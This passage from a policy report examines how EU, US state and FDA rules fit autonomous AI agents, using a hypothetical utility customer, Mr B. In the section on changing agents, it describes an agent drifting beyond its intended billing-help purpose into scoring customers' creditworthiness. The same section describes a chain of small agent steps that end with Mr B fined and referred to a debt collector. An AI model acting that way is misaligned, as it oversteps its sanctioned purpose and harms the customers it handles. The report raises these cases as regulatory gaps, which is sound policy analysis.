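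These rules also cover electricity that customers pay for after they use it. But they don't treat closing an account as an adverse action if the customer is behind on that account. They would help Mr B if a new supplier turned him down, but not if his present supplier disconnected him over the 90-day debt he owes it. State utility rules may help him more, because many of them restrict disconnection when someone at the address depends on medical equipment.

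### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

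DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law also drops annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The most useful parts of the law for someone like Mr B are the right to correct inaccurate personal information after an adverse decision and, in some cases, the right to have a person reconsider the decision. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC criticises the law for exempting many of the organisations likely to use these tools and for letting only the attorney general enforce it. If Mr B's supplier ignored his request for a review, he couldn't sue under this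 law.

### Fixed rules and changing agents

Most of these rules assume that a product has a known purpose and stays roughly the same after it is assessed. An agent that chooses its own steps fits that assumption poorly in three ways.

A system is high-risk under Annex III mainly because of what its developer intends it to do. Suppose a developer sells the supplier an agent to "help customers with their bills", and the agent starts estimating who is likely to pay and treating those customers better. Nobody intended it to judge creditworthiness. The draft guidelines cover linked actions that serve an intended high-risk purpose, so they don't clearly cover a purpose that emerges from the agent's behaviour. If the supplier notices and lets it continue, a regulator could argue that the supplier has changed the purpose and taken on the developer's duties. It is much less clear who is responsible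 if nobody notices.

Article 22's focus on single decisions is also a problem when harm builds up over several steps. An agent might send Mr B a reminder, treat his silence as refusal, add a fee and refer him to a debt collector. Each step may be too small to count as a significant decision under Article 22, even though the sequence does him serious harm. The SCHUFA ruling helps because it applied Article 22 to the earlier step that determined the outcome, rather than only to the final sign-off. But the case concerned one score, and courts would have to extend the ruling to cover a chain in which no single step was decisive.

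The hardest problem is probably deciding whether a new language model counts as a significant change to an agent's design. Under the July regulation, a high-risk system already on the EU market when the new duties begin can stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In the TriAgent test, replacing the model changed the triage level of 8% of patients. That seems significant, but a developer could reply that the agent's own ratings varied more than that between runs of the same model. If regulators accept that argument, an old agent could keep receiving new models for years without meeting the new requirements.

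Both the EU and the FDA let developers get some changes assessed in advance. This works well for a planned update, but the company that supplies the language model may retire it on its own schedule, and a clinic can't describe a successor that doesn't exist yet. The clinic could instead commit to tests that any new model must pass, but those tests would have to be large. Sentinel was tested on only 24 emergencies and caught 23. A new model that caught 85% of emergencies would typically miss three or four of the 24, and the difference from Sentinel's one miss could easily be chance.

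In its draft, the European Commission judges the whole agent by its combined purpose, while the FDA assesses software function by function. Covington notes that the FDA's guidance does not address AI. EU lawmakers have also listed "Agentic AI" among the "emerging" technologies that organisations certifying high-risk systems can apply to assess. In doing so, they recognise that agents need particular expertise, but the listing does not settle how to assess them.

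Many companies mainly want more time or fewer duties. In July 2025, the French developer Mistral joined Airbus and other large European companies in calling for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. EU lawmakers have since granted most of that pause, citing compliance costs and missing standards. The companies had a fair point about standards, since a developer can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has specified. But agents are already in use, so the delay leaves people without protections that were due to take effect this August.

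EDRi and EPIC worry more about whether individuals can enforce their rights. Enforcement may matter more for Mr B than how regulators classify the agent, because a right to human review is of little use to him if the supplier can ignore his request and he can't take the supplier to court.
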